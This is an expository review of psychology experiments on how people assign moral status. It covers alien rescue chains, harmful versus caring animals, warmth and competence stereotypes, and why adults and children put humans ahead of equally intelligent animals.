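| What one species had and the other lacked | Gap in consciousness ratings | Final number of the other species, against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine vision and memory across a one-second delay | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Planning for later days | 10.9 | 13.6 |
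| Combining information across senses and eyes | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| Red blood and DNA like ours | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Moods and trade-offs that affect behaviour | uncertain | 12.0 |
| Self-awareness | 17.2 | 11.6 |

Size and appearance hardly mattered, and four of the five chains for each ended at 10. Self-awareness raised the consciousness ratings most, but of the five mental differences it had the smallest effect on whom people saved. In the other seven pairs, the differences that raised the ratings more also tended to raise the final number.

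These final numbers can't be read as exchange rates between lives, because a chain of ten people can move at most ten steps. It could never end above 20, even if everyone would have let a hundred Rubs die to save ten Geks. Mazor and colleagues say the chains had probably not settled. They also did not register their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which would have ruled out choosing an interpretation after seeing the data.

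An average of 14.4 on the staircase means that about 36 of 50 choices favoured the sharper-sighted aliens, and 11.6 means that about 29 favoured the self-aware ones. If fifty people each flipped a coin, at least 29 would get heads about one time in six, but at least 36 would get heads less than once in 500 tries. The researchers instead compared the results with a simulation in which people saved the larger group 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. The average final number rose above 11 or fell below 9 in only 368 of 10,000 runs, so the result for self-awareness was unusual by that standard too. Either way, the first experiment gives good evidence that people favoured the sharper-sighted aliens and weak evidence that they cared less about self-awareness than about eyesight.

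### One difference at a time

The first experiment also combined findings that could have had separate effects. The visual pair included a memory test, and the self-aware aliens were thieves who hid. In the second experiment, the researchers gave each pair only one difference and dropped the pictures and the scientists' interpretations. They recruited 212 people in two chains of more than a hundred each, so that the numbers could settle, and averaged each chain without its first ten values.

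Telling similar objects apart now had the largest effect, with an average of 16.2 aliens who lacked the ability against 10 who had it. Learning across the one-second delay came next, at 14.6. Recognising oneself in a mirror averaged 12.6, though the two chains gave different results (13.6 and 11.5), and human-like DNA averaged 12.2. The number of limbs, the position of the eyes and the colour of the blood had little effect. Hiding after a theft averaged 9.7, so it gave the aliens no advantage, although people rated the hiders about 8 points more conscious than the aliens who stole without hiding.

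An average of 16.2 means that participants divided roughly evenly when choosing whether to save 10 sharper-sighted aliens or about 16 others. Mazor and colleagues describe this as valuing the sharper-sighted aliens' lives about one and a half times as much. That reasonably describes the participants overall, but it may not describe any individual participant. Some may always have saved the larger group, while others may have saved the sharper-sighted aliens regardless of the numbers.

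The third experiment repeated the second with 390 people in three chains of 130, this time with a plan registered in advance. The average was reliably above 10 for every feature except the number of limbs and hiding. As in the second experiment, passing the mirror test raised consciousness ratings more than any other feature, but fine vision had a larger effect on whom people saved. The researchers also tried leaving out each possible pair of the eight features, and the ratings and rescue decisions matched best without the mirror test and hiding, the two signs of self-awareness.

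Among the other six features, the match was almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.99. But four were bodily, and the other two were the visual abilities, which had by far the largest effects. So we can infer little from the correlation about how consciousness and rescue go together for mental abilities in general.

The mirror result is the better-supported finding. An ability can make a creature seem much more conscious without making people proportionally more willing to save it. Mazor and colleagues find this surprising because philosophers in Kant's tradition connect moral status with self-awareness. But Kant meant a being that can govern itself by reason, which requires much more than using a mirror to wipe dirt off one's forehead. Sytsma and Machery's aliens, whose agency did give them moral protection, may be closer to what he meant.

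The ambiguity of "conscious" may explain part of the mismatch. Phelan and Waytz distinguish several meanings of the word, including being awake, being aware of something in one's surroundings, having experiences that feel a certain way, and having a concept of oneself. Someone who took "conscious" to mean having a concept of oneself would naturally rate an alien that recognises itself in a mirror as highly conscious, but could still believe that the other species feels just as much.

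The wording of the descriptions may also have contributed to the larger effect of fine vision. Participants read that the aliens with poorer vision were "unable to tell the difference" between similar objects, which sounds like an impairment. They read that the aliens who failed the mirror test "ignore the mirror", which a creature might do if it saw its reflection and didn't care. A new experiment could describe poorer vision and failing the mirror test both as inabilities, or both as habits, and test whether fine vision still has the larger effect.

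### Red blood

People may prefer human-like biology for itself or because they take it as a sign of consciousness. In all three experiments, participants who saved the aliens with human-like biology rated them as more conscious than the others, while those who saved the other group saw no difference. Mazor and colleagues offer three explanations. People may have saved the human-like aliens because they thought them more conscious. Something else, such as a religious conviction, may have led people both to save these aliens and to rate them as more conscious. Or, since participants made their choice before they gave their ratings, those who had just let the human-like aliens die may have preferred to think that these were no more conscious than the ones they saved. Piazza and Loughnan had found that people use information about the intelligence of animals they eat in a similarly self-serving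 way.

The researchers then tested the first explanation with 502 new participants. Three alien species differed only in the colour of their blood, and the fire had trapped 10 with red blood, 10 with yellow and 11 with green. Half the participants read that all three species had the same blood temperature, while the other half read that all three had the same level of consciousness and experienced the world in exactly the same way. If people favour red blood because they take it as a sign of consciousness, the second group should have shown no preference for it.

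Most participants in both groups saved the 11 green-blooded aliens, the choice that saved the most lives. Of the 57 who didn't, 52 saved the red-blooded aliens and 5 saved the yellow-blooded ones. The information about consciousness did not weaken this preference, since 29 people saved the red-blooded aliens after reading it, compared with 23 of those who read about temperature. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why biological similarity matters morally. This experiment doesn't support that claim, but it can't refute it either. So few people chose the red-blooded or yellow-blooded aliens that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and some participants may not have believed that minds in such different bodies could be exactly alike.

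Mazor and colleagues suggest that the preference for human-like biology could set a hard limit on the moral status people give AI systems, which are made of very different material. But the aliens with yellow blood in their experiments were still living things that ate berries, and participants never had to choose between a living creature and a machine.

### What the aliens leave out

Participants thought nearly all the aliens seemed conscious. The average rating was about 76 out of 100 in the first experiment and 72 in the second, and the most common answer was 100. The experiments therefore compared creatures that people already thought had minds, and can't show what happens when a creature seems to have no experience at all. This matters most for the pair that differed in moods and trade-offs. Both species in that pair had moods and disliked the cold, so both had some capacity to suffer,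 and participants were judging how feelings affected behaviour. The pair's final number of 12.0 therefore doesn't establish that people care more about planning than about feeling.

Consciousness may also be only part of what people look for when they grant moral status. *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, a preregistered study of 1,493 people, combined direct questions, moral dilemmas and ratings of many different entities. Consciousness and moral status were strongly associated, but participants granted moral status to some entities they did not consider conscious and denied it to some that they did. Their answers fell into distinct patterns that depended partly on their backgrounds. In the alien chains, each person sees a situation that earlier participants created, so the final numbers average over such differences.

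A fire forces people to choose who dies, and here too they may be judging how much each creature has to lose as well as its moral status. Participants also couldn't toss a coin, as someone who thought both groups mattered equally naturally would. When the groups are the same size, people can use even a trivial difference to decide. But tie-breaking can't explain the longer chains, in which many people let several extra aliens die to save the sharper-sighted ones. Extra limbs and hiding also had no reliable effect, so participants weren't favoring just any difference.

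Removing reputation and familiarity makes the results easier to interpret, but both still affect how people judge real animals. A person who saves the sharper-sighted alien may still save a short-sighted family dog before a hawk. Choices among aliens also don't show whether people put humans first because of what humans can do or simply because they are human. *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) compares these two explanations.

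Apart from the thefts, participants also learned little about how the aliens treated one another. They were never told whether a species was gentle or cruel, or whether it looked after its young. *Cruel nature*, which reports four studies using animals, criticizes research on moral status for considering only the capacities to feel and to think. It argues that a harmful or benevolent disposition matters at least as much.

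## Experiments on kindness, care and harmfulness

The criticism comes from the psychologists Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin. In *Cruel nature* they call an animal harmful if people think it has an underlying disposition to hurt others. Many people think a violent criminal temporarily loses some rights, such as the right to go free. The psychologists expected people to judge harmful animals in much the same way, even though few would say a shark is morally responsible for biting.

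### From photographs to stray dogs

The team ran four online surveys of Americans. In the first, participants rated photographs of real animals, some wild and some domesticated. The more harmful an animal seemed, the less moral status participants gave it. This effect was independent of how intelligent the animal seemed and how well participants thought it could feel pleasure and pain.

An animal's appearance in a photograph can also affect how people judge it. *Animal Images Database*, which describes a set of 120 pictures for such research, treats cuteness as a separate influence because people tend to see a creature with big eyes and a round head as vulnerable and in need of protection. Some of the animals that seemed harmful may therefore have received less sympathy because of their looks. The second survey avoided this problem by describing an alien species with various traits, including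 harmfulness. Harmfulness again lowered moral standing independently of intelligence and the capacity to suffer.

In the third survey, participants considered a stray dog in their own neighbourhood. The researchers wanted to know whether a dog loses moral standing because it is vicious or because it is able to do damage. They found that viciousness lowered its standing but the ability to do damage did not, so a vicious dog too weak to injure anyone would still lose standing.

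That finding helps with a problem in how moral standing was measured. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, later adapted the moral standing questions for human subjects. One question was how far the individual deserves protection from harm, and another originally mentioned killing. Someone might approve of killing a dog that attacks people and still believe that it matters as much as any other dog, just as killing a human attacker in self-defence doesn't require denying the attacker's moral status. Low ratings for dangerous animals could therefore reflect a view about self-defence. But people have little need to defend themselves against a feeble dog, so if its temper still lowers its rating, they seem to be judging the dog itself and not just the danger it poses.

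The fourth survey varied how the dog behaved towards other dogs and towards humans. Harmfulness lowered the dog's moral standing mainly because people were concerned for human welfare, which *Cruel nature* calls speciesist. If they objected to cruelty as such, a dog that attacks other dogs should lose about as much standing as one that attacks people.

A wolf caught in a trap suffers whether or not it has ever threatened a shepherd. Piazza and his colleagues consider it unfortunate that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, because sensational news stories may exaggerate a predator's ferocity and distort decisions about its welfare.

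It is also unclear whether kindness raises an animal's moral standing or whether people only penalise harmfulness. Khamitov and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people give harmful creatures less standing than neutral or benevolent ones, which would be true even if benevolent creatures got no more standing than neutral ones. A penalty for harmfulness can't explain why the story of Tahlequah, the mourning orca, moved people, because she was neither harmful nor neutral.

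*Cruel nature* also reports that ratings of the animals' intelligence correlated strongly with ratings of their capacity to suffer, which it presents as contrary to earlier theory. People who learn that an animal is clever may therefore come to think that it feels more. Signs of intelligence could then raise moral concern even among people who think only suffering matters.

*Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015), a review by Goodwin, lists the capacity to suffer, intelligence or autonomy, and disposition as the three main influences on how people judge moral standing. Goodwin helped run the animal surveys, so the review is not independent support for including disposition. Other researchers have reached a related result using a different method.

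### Friendly wallons and clever wallons

Psychologists who study prejudice have found that people judge human groups by their warmth (how well-intentioned they seem) and competence (how capable they seem). Verónica Sevillano and Susan Fiske applied these two dimensions to animals. Faunalytics' *How Stereotyping Affects Our Attitudes And Behavior Toward Animals* summarizes their findings for animal advocates. Dogs and monkeys seemed both warm and competent, while rats, chickens, mice and fish seemed neither. People saw cows, rabbits and pigs as moderately warm but not very competent. Tigers, bears and whales seemed competent but cold, so Tahlequah's mourning may have surprised people partly because they did not expect warmth from a whale.

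In *Stereotypes, emotions, and behaviors associated with animals*, Sevillano and Fiske (2019) avoided such existing impressions by inventing an animal called the wallon and varying only its description. Their 165 participants read about wallons that were friendly or unfriendly and intelligent or unintelligent, then reported what they felt and how they would be inclined to behave. Friendly, intelligent wallons inspired fondness and delight, and unfriendly, unintelligent ones inspired contempt and disgust. Intelligent but unfriendly wallons seemed threatening but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not inspire awe as predators do.

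Friendly but unintelligent wallons produced no particular emotion, even though they were as friendly as the ones that delighted participants. Friendliness seems to have inspired fondness only when combined with intelligence, but with so few participants, the researchers might have missed a weaker response.

Warmth and competence also affected different kinds of behaviour. Participants were more inclined to help and support friendly wallons, and less inclined to kill or trap them. They were more inclined to conserve and monitor intelligent ones, and less inclined to ignore them or let them die off. Tigers fit this pattern, since people have both hunted them and spent money to preserve them.

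In a second study, 112 people judged which of 25 real species suited various scenarios. They tended to match a national health campaign with warm species and restricted conservation areas with competent ones. Some matches differed from the researchers' predictions. According to Faunalytics, for example, participants thought conservation measures more suitable for prey animals than the animals' low competence would suggest. The answers are also limited evidence of moral concern, because a participant who says that biological research best fits rats may be reporting which animals laboratories use, without approving of the practice.

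Competence had a more consistent effect than warmth in another pair of experiments. In *The effects of stereotypes about animals’ competence and warmth on empathy choice*, Swim, Guerriero and colleagues had students choose between two virtual decks of cards before seeing a picture of an animal. Students who chose the "Feel" deck had to write three words about what the animal was experiencing, while those who chose the "Describe" deck wrote three words about its appearance. Each student made 48 choices, three for each of 16 species. Students chose to describe more often than to empathise for every group of animals, but they chose empathy more often for competent species than for less competent ones in both the first study (173 students) and the second (202). Warmth made a difference only in the second. Students who were more willing to empathise with an animal also tended to be willing to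 donate more towards its welfare.

Swim and colleagues attribute the effect of competence to the effort that empathy requires. People may find it easier to imagine what goes on in an elephant's mind than in a lizard's, and the students' ratings of difficulty partly accounted for their choices. But the competent species were all mammals, including cats, horses and lions, while the less competent ones included chickens, ducks, lizards and snakes. Familiarity, or the habit of eating some of these animals, could have produced some of the same differences. Wallons avoid this problem, but participants never saw one and did not have to spend anything to help it.

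Another difficulty is how researchers measure warmth. In *Friends, food or worth fighting for*, Patinadan and Dillon (2022) had about 320 people in Singapore rate 16 animals and found four clusters, which they named Love, Save, Indifferent and Dislike. The clusters suggest that people outside the West also distinguish animals by warmth and competence. But the warmth scale included the words "nice" and "likable", so it is open to Enock and colleagues' objection that a high rating may express only liking. The researchers also named the clusters for how they expected people to feel, which the ratings did not measure.

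Warmth is also broader than care. A friendly wallon presumably won't bite, and participants may have imagined it approaching them like a dog. Care doesn't require this friendliness, since an orca can be devoted to her calf but have no interest in people.

### Morality makes people seem more human

The wallon study measured emotions and inclinations to help or harm, but not how human the wallons seemed. Most research on perceived humanness examines how people judge other people. In *The Central Role of Morality in Perceived Humanness and Unselfish Behaviors*, Prati, Moscatelli and colleagues (2018) point out that warmth combines morality (the intention to do what is right) with sociability (the wish to connect with others). Their first experiment separated the two.

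Each of 242 university students read a short description of one person, supposedly based on what acquaintances had said. The descriptions covered every combination of high and low morality, sociability and competence. One, for example, described Paul as very honest and very intelligent but not very sociable. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how often the person experienced six secondary, or uniquely human, emotions and six primary ones.

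The students gave moral people an average rating of 4.29 for secondary emotions and immoral people 3.36. Neither sociability nor competence made an overall difference. People with both qualities scored slightly lower (3.56) than people with only sociability (3.91) or only competence (4.02). The students also thought that moral people experienced primary emotions less often than immoral people did, so morality raised their ratings only for the secondary, distinctively human emotions.

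The secondary emotions on the list were hope, admiration, optimism, pessimism, regret and remorse. Regret and remorse are close to what people mean by a conscience, so students may have given a dishonest man low ratings for them because he was dishonest, without thinking him any less human. The measure also covers only uniquely human emotions, so sociability could make someone seem more human in Haslam's other sense without affecting these ratings.

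Khamitov and colleagues tested how a person's harmfulness affects the mind others perceive in them. Their first study gave 60 American adults one of three descriptions of a 23-year-old called John. In one, John mugs people at night, often leaves them injured and cheats on his girlfriend. In another, he provides people with food and shelter and is loyal to his girlfriend. In the third, he works in retail. Participants rated John's agency, including his ability to plan, and then judged his moral standing.

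Across six studies, participants attributed less agency and less moral standing to harmful individuals than to neutral or benevolent ones. The finding on agency conflicts with Gray and Wegner's theory of moral typecasting, which predicts that people who do great harm or great good will both seem high in agency. The difference in agency remained when the researchers controlled for how likeable each individual seemed. Participants apparently inferred from the harmful behaviour that the person lacked qualities such as self-control or rationality. The wish to see the person punished played a smaller part.

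These results suggest that people don't judge character and intelligence separately. Among humans, the loss of perceived agency statistically accounted for part of the effect of harmfulness on moral standing. In the animal surveys, the animal's harmful character mattered but its agency did not. Khamitov and colleagues suggest that the results might differ because the animal surveys defined agency narrowly, as effectiveness in pursuing goals, and because people expect so much more agency from humans that a reduction is easier to detect.

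Participants in all of these experiments, including the students who read about Paul, were judging someone they already knew was human. A person who seems a little less human after robbing someone is still a person. An animal that comforts its companion might seem more human for the same reason that honest people do, but experiments about humans can't establish this.

### Why care might count for more than intelligence

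None of the experiments described above directly compares how an animal's care and its intelligence affect people's judgements of it. They vary friendliness, morality or harmfulness, and they measure either perceived humanness or moral concern, or measure both only in judgements of people. Any general contrast between care and intelligence is therefore inferred from experiments with related designs. The orca's care and Betty the crow's toolmaking are examples from different animals, so a direct test would ideally describe one animal in two ways. Some participants would read that an orca stays beside an injured companion, and others that the same orca works out how to free a trapped fish. All of them would then rate how human the orca seems and how wrong it would be to harm it.

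The inference is also weaker than it may look. *Cruel nature* claims that harmfulness matters at least as much as intelligence, but the two qualities gave the wallons different advantages, and the students who chose between decks of cards responded more consistently to competence. Care seems most likely to count for more when people decide whether to help an animal or kill it. There are three possible explanations for this, and each makes a different prediction.

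**Care resembles a core human trait.** People see warmth as a core human trait, so a caring animal may seem more like one of us and receive more concern for that reason. If so, curiosity, another core trait, should also raise concern, even though it shows neither tenderness nor a peaceful disposition. Care should also count for more among people who think warmth is especially important to being human. These studies test neither prediction directly. In *Mangy mutt or furry friend*, Butterfield (2012) expected students to be more willing to help dogs after reading descriptions that emphasised the dogs' human qualities, and the paper's subtitle says that anthropomorphism promotes animal welfare. But a dog that seems more human may also seem friendlier and more sensitive, so such a result would fit the other explanations too.

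Other evidence counts against this explanation. In Phillips's experiment, a lack of morals made a man seem less truly human, but coldness hardly did. Sociability also didn't affect how far people attributed secondary emotions to Paul. Perhaps care makes an animal seem human only when observers read it as a sign of conscience. Philosophers disagree about whether any animal acts from moral motives. Mark Rowlands, whose view *Animal Morality* discusses, argues that some may act from sympathy and compassion. This psychological explanation requires only that observers believe animals have such motives. If it is right, an orca that shares food fairly should seem more human than one that is only affectionate.

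**Care shows that an animal is harmless to us.** On this explanation, an animal's kindness to people should matter far more than its kindness to its own species. A mother bear is a good test because the more fiercely she protects her cubs, the more she seems to care and the more dangerous she is to hikers. If people mainly want to know whether an animal threatens them, they should have less concern for her than for a bear that abandons its cubs and runs away. The other two explanations predict that they will have more concern for the mother who protects her cubs.

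The best support for this explanation is the finding that concern for human welfare drives the effect of harmfulness. Swim and colleagues cite two related findings. In a 1994 study by Opotow, people were more willing to make sacrifices for beetles that were useful to people and did not conflict with human interests. Few people would have thought these beetles especially tender or human. In a later study, people saw dolphins as warmer than sharks and preferred to donate to dolphins, but dolphins differ from sharks in many ways besides the danger they pose.

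The stray dog's temper mattered to people but its power to do harm did not, which suggests that they weren't concerned only with their own safety. They seem to respond to whether an animal means them harm, even when it can't do any, which is closer to how they judge a human enemy than a physical hazard. But this explains reactions to harmful animals better than reactions to caring ones. Readers moved by Tahlequah's devotion to her calf had learned nothing about how she treats people, though they may have assumed that such a devoted animal must be gentle in general.

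**Care implies feeling.** An animal that tends a companion or mourns a calf appears to have emotions, and people may be concerned for it because they think it can suffer. If so, an animal's caring behavior should add little to their concern once they believe that caring and clever animals feel equally. Mourning should also raise concern more than sharing food does, because it is a clearer sign of distress. The harmlessness explanation predicts no such advantage for mourning.

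In the first two surveys in *Cruel nature*, harmfulness lowered moral standing independently of the capacity for pain and pleasure, which is evidence that feeling isn't the whole explanation. Khamitov and colleagues found that harmful corporations also lose moral standing, even though people are reluctant to say that companies feel anything. However, some participants may have interpreted the questions about corporations as asking whether a business deserves legal protection. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found that people also show more concern for AI systems when researchers emphasise the systems' prosociality, but a kind machine may also seem more capable of feeling.

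Even the assumption that people grant moral standing mainly to beings that can feel is uncertain. In a 2026 abstract in National Affairs' *getting philosophical*, Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten call the evidence for this assumption mixed and note that most of it comes from Western participants.

An experiment on humans by Riva, Brambilla and Vaes, described by Prati and colleagues, adds support for the explanation. People who lacked moral qualities seemed less human and, in turn, seemed to feel less social pain, the kind that comes from rejection or loss. Perceived humanness and perceived suffering may therefore be parts of one process, in which a good character makes a being seem more human and its losses seem more painful. This would also explain why controlling for pain and pleasure left so much of the effect of character in the animal surveys, since an animal might feel an injury as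 keenly as any other and still be unable to grieve. Researchers could test this by describing two orcas equally sensitive to physical pain, only one of which mourns, and asking participants separately about each orca's grief, its danger to humans and how human it seems.

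## How species membership and self-interest compete with mental abilities

People tend to care more about a creature when they learn that it can think or feel. This might explain why they put humans ahead of other animals, since most humans reason, plan and talk better than any other animal. But people who say that humans come first because humans can reason may be giving a reason they thought of when asked, rather than the one that moves them.

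People may value humans above animals because they sincerely believe that humans have greater mental abilities, or they may favour their own species whatever its abilities. They may also adjust their beliefs to fit their conduct. Someone who eats pork, for example, has a motive to think that pigs are unintelligent or that a pig's intelligence doesn't matter. These explanations can't be separated by observing everyday choices, because almost every human has greater mental abilities than almost every animal, and because humans benefit from much of what they do to animals. Researchers have therefore used imagined animals as clever as humans, compared adults with children, and compared animals that people eat with animals they don't.

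### Chimpanzees as clever as humans

Caviola et al. tested two versions of the idea that people value beings for their mental abilities. On the individual version, people consider each being's own abilities, so a chimpanzee as clever as a human should matter to them as much as the human does. On the species-level version, they consider what members of its species can typically do, which could explain why they protect a human with a severe cognitive disability more than a cleverer animal. The researchers recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed various checks.

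In the first study, 250 participants read about scientists who watched chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species acted mainly on impulse and could not plan or tell right from wrong. Others had some language, made simple plans, had a basic moral sense and could feel grief and guilt. The text stated that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had exactly the same abilities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally. Caviola et al. stress that they invented this equality for the experiment and do not believe it is true of disabled people. Participants then imagined that two of these individuals had a fatal disease but there was medicine for only one.

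Another 253 people considered similar choices after reading that scientists might one day enhance the minds of humans and chimpanzees. The abilities in these choices ranged from those of an ordinary animal to well above those of an ordinary human. The table shows whom participants thought they should save.

| Abilities of the two individuals | The human | Either, equally | The chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
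| Impaired humans: human more able | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Impaired humans: both at the lower level | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Impaired humans: both at the higher level | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Impaired humans: chimpanzee more able | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Enhanced minds: human more able | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Enhanced minds: equally able | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Enhanced minds: chimpanzee more able | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

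When participants chose between saving a human and an equally able chimpanzee, only about a fifth to a quarter were indifferent, as they would be if they valued individuals only for their mental abilities. Most of the rest saved the human. Caviola et al. conclude that species matters more to people than abilities do, but abilities also affected the choice. When the scenario included enhanced minds, the share who saved the human fell by 32 percentage points as the chimpanzee went from less able than the human to more able, and more than a quarter of participants saved the more able chimpanzee.

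Participants might have saved the human because they privately doubted that any chimpanzee could be so clever. To rule this out in the first study, the researchers asked everyone to rate each individual's mental abilities out of 100. They excluded 41 people, about one in seven of those recruited, who rated chimpanzees at least five points below humans they had just read were equally able. The remaining participants had accepted that the abilities were equal and still mostly saved the human, so a belief in greater human abilities, whether sincere or self-serving, does not explain their choice. Some of those excluded may have been protecting a belief in human superiority, while others may simply not have believed the story. Including them did not change the pattern of results.

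A human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities still differ in other ways. Participants may have assumed that the human had more years to live, or had parents who would grieve. Someone who saves the human for those reasons isn't doing so because of species itself, so the proportions in the table are better read as upper limits on species bias than as measurements of it.

The same studies also asked participants to choose between two humans or two chimpanzees of unequal ability. In the first study, 48 per cent preferred the abler chimpanzee, but only 32 per cent preferred the abler human. In the second, the figures were 62 and 51 per cent. Someone who thinks that abilities determine moral status should apply that principle to both species. Participants may instead have felt that it is indecent to rank people by intelligence, which few people feel about ranking chimpanzees. However, a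 later experiment found no sign of this difference among American adults and only a slight one among Spanish adults.

### What a species can usually do

Caviola et al. tested whether people judge individuals by what is typical of their species. They asked 559 people about monkeys or about extraterrestrials called Atlans. One group read that typical Atlans have complex language, culture and politics, but that a few severely disabled Atlans have minds like a monkey's. Another group read that most Atlans have minds like a monkey's, but that a few special ones are as clever as people. An Atlan with a simple mind was therefore a disabled member of a clever species for one group and an ordinary member of a simple species for the other. If people judge by what is typical of the species, they should protect the disabled Atlan more than the ordinary one.

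Across the choices between a human and an Atlan, 55 per cent of participants favoured the human when Atlans were typically clever and 60 per cent when Atlans were typically simple. Neither this difference nor the difference in any single choice was significant, but in all four choices the average answer leaned in the predicted direction, by 0.15 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The study is good evidence against a large effect of what is typical for a species, but it does not rule out a small one. The researchers checked whether participants knew what the typical member of the species was like, but not whether they remembered how clever each individual was.

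An individual's own abilities mattered more. When participants chose between a clever Atlan and a human with a simple mind, the average answer fell at the midpoint of the scale, so the usual preference for the human disappeared. Some philosophers argue that humans deserve priority because of the abilities typical of humans. That argument may be sound, but it doesn't appear to describe how most of these participants reached their answers.

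### Loyalty or superiority

People might save a human over a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities out of loyalty, just as parents save their own child first and expect other parents to save theirs. Or they might think that humans are worth more, in which case even a chimpanzee ought to save the human first.

Caviola et al. separated these attitudes by changing the species of the rescuer. In their scenario, an accident had trapped some impaired humans and some equally able chimpanzees, and only one individual could bring food to either group. When that individual was a human, 79 per cent of participants said he should feed the humans. When it was a chimpanzee, 60 per cent said it should feed the chimpanzees. Loyalty explains why most people approved of a chimpanzee putting its own kind first, but not why 40 per cent thought it should feed the humans.

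In another study, participants judged whom a rescuer should save, and could answer that the rescuer should flip a coin. The scenarios involved humans and two extraterrestrial species, Atlans and Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds. Fifty-six per cent said that a human should save a human over an Atlan, and 40 per cent said that an Atlan should save an Atlan over a human. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, neither of which belonged to its species, 72 per cent wanted a coin toss, 18 per cent favoured the human and 10 per cent favoured the Bredlan. If many people believed that humans are worth more than other equally intelligent beings, far more should have chosen the human. Among beings with advanced minds, most of the priority that people give to humans therefore looks like loyalty to their own species. The researchers had expected religious participants to be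 more inclined to think humans superior, but found no such association.

In the study that varied what was typical of a species, 85 per cent of participants favoured humans over monkeys, compared with 60 per cent who favoured humans over typically simple Atlans. A follow-up with 249 people found the same gap, and also found that 57 per cent would harm a monkey to help a human, while only 35 per cent would harm an Atlan. Participants rated typical monkeys and typical Atlans as about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, but they considered the monkey more of an animal, giving it an average rating of 6.5 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the Atlan.

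Caviola et al. suggest that some people may be biased against animals specifically, in addition to favouring humans. They call this finding tentative because they noticed the gap only after running the earlier study, and participants may have had trouble imagining a highly intelligent monkey. They also point out that people are used to treating animals, but not extraterrestrials, as inferior. If habit causes the bias, it should be weaker in people who have taken less part in using animals, and young children are the obvious group to ask.

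### Children on sinking boats

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats they would save. Nobody aboard could swim, and there was time to save only one boat. The numbers of people, dogs and pigs on the boats varied between versions of the question, and participants could answer that they couldn't decide.

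When the choice was between one person and one dog, 85 per cent of adults saved the person and 8 per cent saved the dog. Among the children, 35 per cent saved the person, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Children did favour one person over one pig, by 57 per cent to 18, but adults did so by 93 per cent to 3. The two groups disagreed more when more animals were at stake. Seventy-one per cent of the children would save a hundred dogs over one person, while 61 per cent of the adults would save the person. Most children would also save ten pigs over one person.

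The children differed from adults even when the numbers were equal, and the results held when the researchers removed children who had, for instance, saved ten plates instead of a person, so the children were not just picking the bigger number. In a second study, 61 children aged seven to nine and 64 adults said what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The answers were much the same, which shows that the children were not only reporting which animals they liked. However, the children now favoured people over dogs by a small margin.

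Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so a lower opinion of animals' minds does not explain why the adults put humans first. Within each age group, people who saw a wider gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more. Beliefs about the capacity to feel made no reliable difference, which is surprising if people care mainly about suffering. Regular contact with dogs made a large difference to the children in the first study. On a scale from about −15 (always save the dogs) to 15 (always save the people), children with such contact averaged −2.3 and the others 2.4.

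Wilks and colleagues suggest that children learn from their society that humans are morally special, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out how people use animals. Their evidence for the timing is indirect, because they found no reliable change between the ages of five and nine and didn't follow participants as they grew up. Even with equal ratings of animals' minds, children may care about species as much as adults do but attach less importance to intelligence, so that an animal's lack of intelligence counts less against it.

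### Purple monkeys and green monkeys

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They told a story to 58 American and 94 Spanish children aged six to ten, and to 64 American and 91 Spanish adults. In the story, a magical snowfall long ago had made some people and monkeys much smarter and others less so. A picture showed the smart people and monkeys in one colour and the less smart ones in another. The smart people and smart monkeys were equally smart, and could talk, plan and solve hard puzzles. All the people and monkeys could feel pain and emotion to the same degree.

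The choices again involved sinking boats. The approximate percentages below are worked out from the average scores in the paper. In each cell, the first number is the percentage who saved a smart person and the second is the percentage who saved the monkey. The rest couldn't decide.

| The monkey is | US children | US adults | Spanish children | Spanish adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less smart than the person | 36 / 48 | 80 / 3 | 60 / 33 | 74 / 2 |
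| equally smart | 36 / 22 | 66 / 3 | 53 / 35 | 64 / 3 |
| smarter than any person | 22 / 64 | 47 / 27 | 27 / 71 | 42 / 33 |

When the person and the monkey were equally smart, about two thirds of the adults in each country saved the person and almost none saved the monkey. The children were much more divided. If children differed from adults only in how much they valued intelligence, the two groups should have made similar choices when intelligence was equal. They didn't, which supports the conclusion that children give less weight to species.

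The researchers also measured how much weight participants gave to intelligence by varying only the monkey's intelligence and checking how their choices changed. Scores ranged from −4 to 4, with positive scores meaning that participants favoured the smarter being. The supplement to *Becoming Speciesist* reports averages of 0.51 for Spanish adults and 0.50 for Spanish children. American adults scored 0.56, but American children scored −0.24, which does not differ reliably from zero. The Spanish results give the clearest comparison, because the children valued intelligence about as much as the adults did but put people first less often. The American children seem to have given less weight to both intelligence and species membership. They were also younger than the Spanish children, at 6.7 years on average against 8.5, so the difference between the countries may be due to age.

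Intelligence also affected the adults' choices. Among the Americans, 3 per cent saved a monkey that was as smart as the person, but 27 per cent saved one that was smarter than any person. The Spanish study also asked about one smart person against five monkeys. When the monkeys were less smart, about 52 per cent of adults saved the person and 36 per cent saved the monkeys. When the monkeys were as smart as the person, 33 per cent saved the person and about half saved the monkeys. So greater intelligence rarely led adults to save a single animal over a human, but it could lead more of them to save five monkeys than one person. Children and adults did not differ significantly in these choices of one against five. The researchers find this hard to interpret, because the answers depend on species, intelligence and numbers all at once.

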